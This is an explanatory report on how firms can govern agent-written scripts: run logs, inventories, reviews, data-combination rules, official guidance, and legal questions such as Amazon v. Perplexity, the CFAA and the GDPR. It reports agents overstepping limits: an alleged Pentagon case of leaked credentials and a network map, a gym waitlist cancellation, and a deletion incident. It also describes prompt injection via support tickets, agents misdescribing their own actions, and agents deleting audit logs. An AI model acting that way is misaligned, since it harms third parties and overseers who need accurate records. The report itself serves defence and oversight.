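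Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds unclassified but restricted information. It runs on NIPRNet, a heavily secured network that connects to the internet. According to Wired's sources, the contractor gave the agent their own login so it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and a way around the normal login controls.

The sources say the agent then appears to have sent login details, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had flagged the site as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers give instructions to a coding agent. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* says there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* reports that Wired also found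 no indication that hackers had entered a classified system. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the leak of credentials as confirmed, but the other accounts are more cautious.

Accenture didn't say who investigated. It also didn't say whether it denies that the contractor connected the agent, or only that anyone did something wrong. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Wired's sources claim that Accenture initially failed to report the incident to the government. Contractors must report certain incidents within 72 hours, but IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established whether that rule applied.

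Matt Triner, founder of an IT consultancy in Washington, told Wired that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. Accenture holds more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, which gives it a strong interest in the outcome but isn't evidence that its denial is false.

If the sources are right, almost none of the records in the table existed for the agent's access. The agent saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf, so the system's history would probably show the contractor as the author. A personal account would also have kept the agent's sessions out of any account the employer managed.

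### Recording the agent, the user and the task

If the agent has its own identity, linked to the person who operates it as NIST recommends, the log can name both Maria and the agent. A useful record of one run of her script would look something like this:

```text
run:      2026-11-02-0417
agent:    finance-agent
user:     maria.lopez
task:     "Which customers with an overdue invoice
          opened a support ticket in October?"
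script:   overdue-tickets, version 3
read:     accounting/invoices   12,400 records
          helpdesk/tickets       3,150 records
changed:  nothing
```

No single system has all of this information. The accounting service records which account sent each request, but not why. The harness records what Maria asked the agent to do, and a gateway between the agent and the network records what the script requested from every service. To link these records, the firm has to send the agent's traffic through a gateway and have the harness attach the same run number to every request.

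The harness should copy the task description from Maria's own message rather than let the agent write it, because an agent that had followed a hostile support ticket could describe its actions as routine. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Cybersecurity agencies have warned that a faulty or malicious agent could delete audit records, according to InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026).

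One summary per run also makes the log easier to read. A weekly script that sends 187 requests per run produces 9,724 log entries a year across the two services, but only 52 summaries.

A firm that gives an agent its own accounts has to open one in every service the agent uses and close them all when it retires the agent. A standard called SCIM can automate this for services that support it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose testing SCIM and several other standards at NIST. They also ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. A permanent `finance-agent` is easier to manage, but its account mixes requests from many unrelated tasks. Creating a new identity for each task keeps those requests separate, but somebody then has to create and remove thousands of identities.

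This is harder with agents from outside the company. A gym can't give an identity to its customers' agents, and if a customer shares a password with one, the gym may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says that FIDO, a standards body for sign-in, is working on credentials that link agents to their users, but the work is at an early stage.

Even a complete log records only who did what. According to Enterprise Security Tech, a hijacked agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or alter contracts while its log entries look legitimate. The firm could use the log to identify which run to investigate, but only after somebody noticed a problem.

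### An inventory with expiry dates

A log covers every run, including scripts that the agent writes once and discards. For scripts that people keep, the firm also needs a list. An entry could be as short as this:

```yaml
script:       overdue-tickets, version 3
owner:        Maria Lopez, finance
purpose:      weekly list for the credit meeting
reads:        accounting/invoices, helpdesk/tickets
writes:       nothing
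output_to:    finance team folder
reviewed_by:  Tom Baker, IT
expires:      2027-01-31
```

This restores most of what a registered connector provided. Writing the entry takes Maria a few minutes, and the agent can draft it from the code. She still has to check it, because an agent can describe its own script wrongly. The gateway can help by comparing the `reads` line with the services the script actually contacts.

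The owner has to be a person. Surace, an expert quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, wants somebody to sign off on what each agent can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take. If Maria leaves, the firm should give the script to someone else or stop it.

People will ignore the expiry date unless something happens when it passes. The simplest method is for the gateway to block a script after its date until the owner renews the entry. This stops forgotten scripts automatically, but it may also stop a script someone depends on, so the gateway should send the owner a reminder a week or two earlier.

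Some people will forget to register their scripts, and others will choose not to. The firm can look for unregistered scripts by comparing its logs with the inventory. If the helpdesk log has 63 requests in a minute from a Python program every Monday and the inventory has no matching entry, somebody can ask Maria about it. The firm can also review the active tokens that many services list for administrators. Both checks miss an agent that runs on a personal laptop and operates a website through an ordinary browser session. NIST acknowledges that agents on local machines make a central register difficult to maintain.

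### Reviewing a script before someone reuses it

A one-off script can cause harm before anyone has time to read it, so a review is most useful when someone wants to run the script again. For Maria's script, the reviewer would check which addresses it contacts, whether it changes anything, where the results go, which packages it installs and whether it contains a password. Ordinary software can do part of this by listing every address and request type in the code.

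The approval should apply to one exact version of the script. The firm can store the script's *hash*, a short string that software calculates from the file's contents and that changes if even one character is edited. Before each run, the gateway or the machine running the script checks that the file's current hash matches the approved one. If an agent repairs the script after the helpdesk changes its API, the hashes no longer match and the new version needs another review. This stops an agent from adding a destination unnoticed, but even a small repair may have to wait for a reviewer.

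The reviewer should also check a few results by hand, because reading the code for security problems may not reveal a faulty match between customers and tickets.

All this takes time. Suppose each of the firm's 400 employees has an agent write one script a month, and a review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing everything would take

400 × 20 = 8,000 minutes ≈ 133 hours a month,

which is most of one person's job. If the reviewer has to hurry, the approvals will mean little.

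### Data that agents may not combine

Some data is harmless on its own but sensitive when combined, like the anonymous staff survey and the staff directory. In the Pentagon case, Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, warned that unclassified details can together reveal classified information, IBTimes UK reports.

The firm could give each source a *data class* and list the classes that one run may not combine. The gateway could check the list like this:

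```python
FORBIDDEN = [{"staff_survey", "staff_directory"}]

def allow_read(run, data_class):
    combined = run.classes_read | {data_class}
    for group in FORBIDDEN:
        if group <= combined:      # the run would hold them all
            refuse("This run may not combine these sources.")
    run.classes_read = combined
```

An agent that has downloaded the survey can't download the directory in the same run. The rule has to apply at download because the script matches the two in memory, where the gateway can't inspect them.

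The agent could still save the survey to a file and fetch the directory the next day. To prevent this, the firm has to erase the sandbox after each run or label every saved file with its data class. It also has to classify the sources and identify the dangerous combinations in advance. With 50 sources there are 1,225 possible pairs, so the firm would probably start with the obvious ones, such as those containing health data or anonymous answers.

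Booth and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem. They ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of the combined data when an agent gains access to new tools, and how it should decide whether the user may see the combined answer.

### What do official bodies recommend?

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, it is the five countries' first joint guidance specifically on agents and makes over 100 recommendations in 30 pages. The agencies want each agent to have a verified identity and temporary credentials, and a person to approve actions with serious consequences. They list accountability as one of five main categories of risk, because agents' decisions are hard to audit and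 their logs can be difficult to analyse.

Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data and would ideally limit them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out using an agent for Maria's list, since invoices and customers' complaints are sensitive. The agencies also suggest looking for other ways to automate repetitive work. For a weekly list, a reviewed script that runs without an agent would fit that advice well.

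The agencies say companies should manage agents within their existing security programmes. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* also quotes their warning that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents. The principle that every account needs an owner applies to agents as well as employees, but an annual review of accounts would miss a script that an agent wrote and everyone forgot within a few months.

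NIST's work on identity is more technical and less advanced. Booth and colleagues' concept paper consists mostly of questions, including how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples, but its official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments. It covers agents inside companies and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a gym customer's assistant, for later.

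Companies that answered a separate NIST request for information broadly agreed on how to control agents' access. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and others as supporting unique credentials for agents, limited permissions and very fast ways to cancel them. Okta sells identity software, so its support is unsurprising. The filings also describe NIST's existing digital identity rules as the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

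In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten practices for dealing with incidents in which an agent goes wrong. They cover preparing for such incidents, detecting and responding to them, recovering, and reporting them. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the practices are voluntary. A firm with no list of its agents' scripts and credentials would find them hard to follow, because it wouldn't know what to switch off.

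### Should a firm forbid these scripts or approve them?

The simplest policy is to forbid agents from writing their own connectors. This may well be right on a network with military or medical secrets, especially if the network blocks unapproved programs. Without such a block, a written ban depends on people obeying it. The Defense Department had already barred its staff from using Claude when Wired published its report. If the allegations are true, a contractor used it anyway. One alleged violation is little evidence of how many people follow such rules, however.

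A ban can also make the remaining use harder to see. If Maria's employer forbids the script and she still needs the list by Monday, she can use a personal account, which leaves the firm with no log or inventory entry. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure way is also easy.

It isn't clear how many employees use agents without approval. ITPro reports that Ping Identity found many businesses deploy agents faster than they can secure them. It also reports that Aaron Rose of Check Point hinted that many more incidents like the PocketOS deletion are happening quietly. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit if customers worry about these risks. Neither statement shows how common unapproved use is, or whether bans increase it.

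The opposite policy is to have somebody approve every script. The firm would then know about every script, but Maria's five-minute question could take two days, which removes the main reason for using an agent. Too many requests also make people less careful about what they approve. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop.

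A firm can avoid both extremes by matching the effort to what the script does:

| What the script does | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Reads approved sources once | Allows it and logs the run |
| Reads approved sources regularly | Adds it to the inventory and reviews it |
| Changes data or contacts a new service | Requires approval before the first run |
| Combines forbidden data classes | Refuses |

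If 300 of the 400 monthly scripts only read approved sources once, the reviewer has 100 left to check, which takes about 33 hours instead of 133. Maria can get her overdue list immediately. She still has to wait before her agent can contact the courier, but only the first time anyone at the firm needs that access.

The firm accepts some risk in return, since nobody reads most one-off scripts before they run. Somebody must therefore check the run summaries regularly for surprises, such as an agent that downloaded all 12,400 invoices to answer a question about one customer.

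## When may an agent's script use someone else's service or data?

Maria's firm can approve her script for looking up deliveries in the courier's system, but the courier may not want programs using that system, and customers may not expect the firm to look up their deliveries with a script. A script that uses someone else's service can need four separate permissions.

| Permission | Where it comes from | How Maria's script could lack it |
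|---|---|---|
| The account holder's | The person or firm with the account | It uses a colleague's login without asking |
| The service's | The company that runs the service, mostly through its terms | The courier's terms forbid automated access |
| The law's | Statutes on computer misuse | It enters an area that is closed to her |
| That of the people in the data | Their consent, or data protection rules that stand in for it | The firm uses complaints for a purpose customers wouldn't expect |

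An agent usually has the account holder's permission, because the account holder gave it the task, but it can easily lack one of the other permissions without noticing.

### What counts as unauthorised access?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. Breaking it can be a crime, and a company can also sue over it. For the kind of claim discussed below, the company has to show at least $5,000 in damage, according to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini.

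The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to those records whatever his reason for reading them. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and said a person exceeds their access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

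If Maria may read every helpdesk ticket, she probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by having an agent download all 3,150, even for an improper reason, though the firm could dismiss her for it. The law is less clear about the 30 legal tickets that the web page hides but the server still returns. No technical barrier blocks access to them, but the firm may have a written rule against reading them. The Supreme Court has left open whether breaking such a rule counts as unauthorized access under the CFAA.

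Public data has no access barrier, but a script that scrapes it can still breach a site's user agreement. The company hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this wasn't access without authorization. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

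### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first appeals court ruling on AI agents under the CFAA concerns a shopping agent in a browser. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

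Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products weren't allowed in Amazon's store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called a *user-agent string*. Perplexity declined to use one that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) complained that this interfered with its efforts to manage security risks, and pointed to reports that prompt injection could make Comet steal data. Perplexity replied publicly that "your user agent works for you" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon sued in November 2025.

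Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and has its own shopping assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. An agent doesn't look at advertisements. Amazon's security complaint could still be valid, since Comet handled customers' accounts and read text from strangers.

### Is the user's consent enough?

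Amazon's customers logged in to their own accounts and asked Perplexity's Assistant to shop for them. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* presents the argument for Perplexity, which is that the Assistant didn't bypass any barrier because the account holder had given it access.

Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users had let it into their accounts, but Facebook had told it to stop. The court held that Power Ventures needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'.

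On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed that decision and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Comet's access, whatever its customers had allowed (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). The lawyer Kieran McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), called the decision a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents after *Van Buren*. The injunction never took effect, because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026)).

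On 4 August, the panel lifted the injunction because Perplexity probably hadn't "accessed" Amazon's computers. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a different view, that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report quoted by Stockopedia.

The court first found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon's servers. It then found that Perplexity had not used the Assistant to gain access, because the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The user was the person who accessed Amazon's computers. The court added that courts should read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused, and that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals.

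The new ruling doesn't settle whether the customers' permission would have been enough, because that question matters only if Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* still stands, and the ruling offers little protection to a company whose own servers access a platform after the platform has told it to stay out.

### How does the case stand now?

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, and relied more on contract law than on hacking law.

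Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's own employees did might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would avoid the problem that a tool isn't a person. By 1 December the judge had removed parts of the suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the assistant on those devices works through Perplexity's servers, the August reasoning would not protect it. No court has yet decided who wins.

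### Does the reasoning carry over to scripts?

Suppose Maria's agent writes and runs its courier script on her laptop. The laptop contacts the courier, while the AI company's servers only supply the code. This closely resembles Comet, so under the August ruling Maria would be accessing the courier's system, and the AI company probably wouldn't be. The AI company is even less involved when a saved script runs every Monday without a model.

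The legal consequences for the AI company could change if the same script runs in a sandbox on the company's own servers, or sends its requests through another company's gateway, because a computer belonging to the AI company or the gateway's operator then contacts the courier directly. Ropes & Gray warn that courts may judge such designs differently, and *Power Ventures* is one reason they might.

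None of this settles whether Maria has authorization. If the courier has a documented API and issued her a key for it, she has a strong case that she does. If the agent copied the requests behind the courier's website and uses her login cookie, she can argue that she is only reading her own firm's delivery records. That argument gets weaker if the courier writes to tell her to stop. If the script changes a number in the web address and retrieves another firm's records, she has probably accessed data that is off limits to her, even if the server didn't check her permissions.

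The ruling binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit and covers only the CFAA and a similar California law. In New York, Reddit is suing Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company that it accuses of scraping data for Perplexity. Koenig (2026) reported in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that a judge there largely refused to dismiss the claims and was not persuaded that the scraper's legitimate uses excused Oxylabs.

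A strict reading of the CFAA would also affect people other than shoppers. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, told the Ninth Circuit that journalists and researchers study platforms using scrapers and browser extensions that work through volunteers' accounts. A platform could have its own reasons for refusing to allow this.

### Who is answerable if the user didn't know?

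If the user is the one who accesses the service, a lot depends on what the user knew. In the Melbourne gym case, an agent cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list after its user asked about moving up. IBTimes UK points to three offences in Australia's federal Criminal Code and says all three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. It reports no charges.

The wording of the Code supports this. Section 478.1 covers access to or changes to *restricted data*, meaning data behind an access control system such as a login. The prosecution must prove that the person caused the access or change, intended it, and knew it was unauthorised (Mondaq's *Does Logging Into Another Person's Social Media Account*). The maximum sentence is two years. Section 477.2 covers changes that impair data and carries up to ten years. For that offence, the person must know the change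 is unauthorised but need only be reckless about whether it impairs anything (Potts Lawyers' *Unauthorised Modification Of Data To Cause Impairment*). Victoria, the state that includes Melbourne, has an offence much like section 478.1 that also requires knowledge (Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Have you been charged with Unauthorised Access*).

Section 476.2 requires only that a person's conduct "substantially contributes" to the change. The user had set up the agent, given it his account and asked the question, so proving that he caused the cancellation might not be the main difficulty. Knowledge is much harder to prove, because by his account he learned of the cancellation only afterwards and told the agent to reverse it. These offences don't punish carelessness about authorization, such as merely suspecting that an agent might break a rule and letting it run anyway.

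The defence of not knowing weakens once the agent has reported what it did. If it tells its user that the server accepts cancellations of other people's reservations, and he then asks it to cancel two more, he makes that request knowing whose reservations they may be. The same could apply to a manager who reads in a run summary that a script opened records it shouldn't have, and then schedules it to run again next week.

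An agent can't stand trial. At the Perplexity hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers presumably knew nothing about the gym. So a stranger can lose a place in a class, or a company can lose its data, without anyone having committed a crime. The injured person may still be able to sue for negligence, which requires carelessness but not knowledge. A lawsuit would be worthwhile over a deleted database, but hardly over a place in a gym class.

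Agent makers may not be safe from such suits either. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understood the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG also relayed their requests through many addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. He thinks that courts will now look closely at how much an AI company helps its users, and that nobody yet knows how much help would make the company liable.

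### What services' terms can forbid

A person can normally breach a contract without knowing about the rule they broke. When people sent Meta's assistant Muse to shop on Amazon in September 2026, Amazon showed them a notice that an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". In the notice, Amazon blames the customer, who has a contract with it and has agreed to the conditions even without reading them. The Ninth Circuit noted in August that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through such terms.

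Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from its assistant, Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Constantin reports that Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that the assistant can use passwords without seeing them.

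Software companies have put similar limits on their APIs. In May 2025, Slack changed its API terms to forbid bulk export of messages through the API and the use of Slack data to train large language models. For new apps that companies sell outside Slack's own marketplace, it cut the main method of reading messages to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages each. At that rate, a channel with 30,000 messages takes

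30,000 / 15 = 2,000 minutes ≈ 33 hours.

Slack's new rate limit doesn't apply to apps that a customer builds for its own use. These apps can still make at least 50 requests a minute, each returning up to 1,000 messages, so reading the same channel takes 30 requests and less than a minute. A script that a firm's agent writes for the firm's own workspace seems to be exempt too. An agent-written connector may therefore be faster than one the firm could buy, although the ban on bulk export still matters if the script keeps a copy of everything it reads.

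Slack's owner, Salesforce, presented the changes as a way to protect customers' data now that demand for it from AI systems is so high. The concern is fair, because messages can also leak from a search company that copies them all. But Salesforce also sells AI products that search Slack. Glean, which sells a competing search product, told its customers that the changes would make it harder for them to use their own data with the AI system they chose.

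Glean loses business under such rules, but its argument about whose data it is has merit. A firm's employees wrote the messages, and the firm pays Slack to store them. But the firm also agreed to terms on how it may export them, and unlimited downloads cost the service money. Goldman sees the same difficulty in the Amazon case. If every website can forbid agents in its terms, people risk breaking a contract during ordinary errands, but operators also need some way to refuse visitors they don't want.

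Maria should therefore check the courier's terms before she reuses her script. The terms may forbid automated requests, or allow them but forbid passing the replies to an AI model. A term that forbids only "training" wouldn't cover a script that gives a model 41 rows to answer a question, unless the AI company then trains on what customers send it.

### Using personal data for a new purpose

The people named in the invoices and tickets have no say in the firm's contracts, but in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects their personal data. Even an invoice to a company can contain personal data, such as the name and email address of the employee who pays it. Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This applies whether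 a person or an agent wrote the script.

The firm collected email addresses on invoices to get paid, and complaints in tickets to solve customers' problems. The overdue list uses both for a different purpose. Unless customers consent or a specific law applies, the firm has to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original ones. The GDPR lists what to consider, including the link between the purposes, what customers would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards are in place.

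Suppose the finance team wants the list to avoid sending stern reminders to customers who are disputing their bills. The purposes are closely linked, customers would probably welcome the use, and the list needs only an address, a ticket number and a date. This use is likely compatible. Now suppose the team has a model search the complaints for signs that a customer is ill or has lost a job, and uses the results to decide who gets credit. Few customers asking for help would expect this use, its consequences could be serious, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. The firm would almost certainly need a separate legal basis, such as explicit consent. The script would hardly differ between the two cases, so nobody can tell whether a use is compatible by reading the code.

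The GDPR also requires an organisation to use no more data than the purpose needs. The script downloads all 3,150 tickets to find 41 of them. If the helpdesk can search by email address, the agent could request only the tickets of the 40 or so customers with overdue invoices. That would take fewer requests than downloading all 63 pages, and the script would not copy other customers' complaints. Joining sources can also identify people who were anonymous in each source, and the GDPR applies to the combined data.

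Not knowing about an infringement protects a firm much less here than it would protect the gym user in a criminal court. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that authorities can fine a company for an intentional or negligent infringement even if its managers knew nothing about it. A firm that lets agents combine customer data without any check would struggle to show that it had been careful. The maximum fine for breaking these principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

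A private person whose agent searches their own messages is mostly outside these rules, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities.

### Do users have a right to their own data?

Under the EU's GDPR, people can also ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and should normally get it within a month. If the organisation processes the data by computer on the basis of consent or a contract, they can get the data they provided in a machine-readable format, or have it sent directly to another organisation where technically feasible. An agent could write the request and process the file. But the file can take a month to arrive, so this doesn't replace an API, and these rights cover only the person's own data. A gym member could get their booking history but not the names on the waiting list.

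Users have stronger rights to their data on the largest platforms. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires companies designated as gatekeepers, including Amazon for its marketplace, to give users free and continuous access to the data they provide or generate on the platform. Users can authorise another company to receive that data. A European customer could use this right to let an agent read their order history, but the Act doesn't require Amazon to let the agent shop.

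The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers devices that connect to the internet. In the EU, the owner of a connected bed like Steinberger's can generally demand its readily available data from the company that holds it, free of charge and, where technically feasible, in real time. The owner can also have the data sent to someone else, but the right to the data doesn't include a right to change the bed's temperature.

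Maria's firm has weaker legal grounds in its dispute with a helpdesk provider that restricts its API. The GDPR's rights of access belong to individuals, so a company can't use them to get its business records. The Data Act lets business customers take their data when they switch cloud services, including helpdesk software, but it gives them no general right to download everything each Monday while they remain customers. A firm that needs such access has to negotiate for it, preferably before signing the contract.
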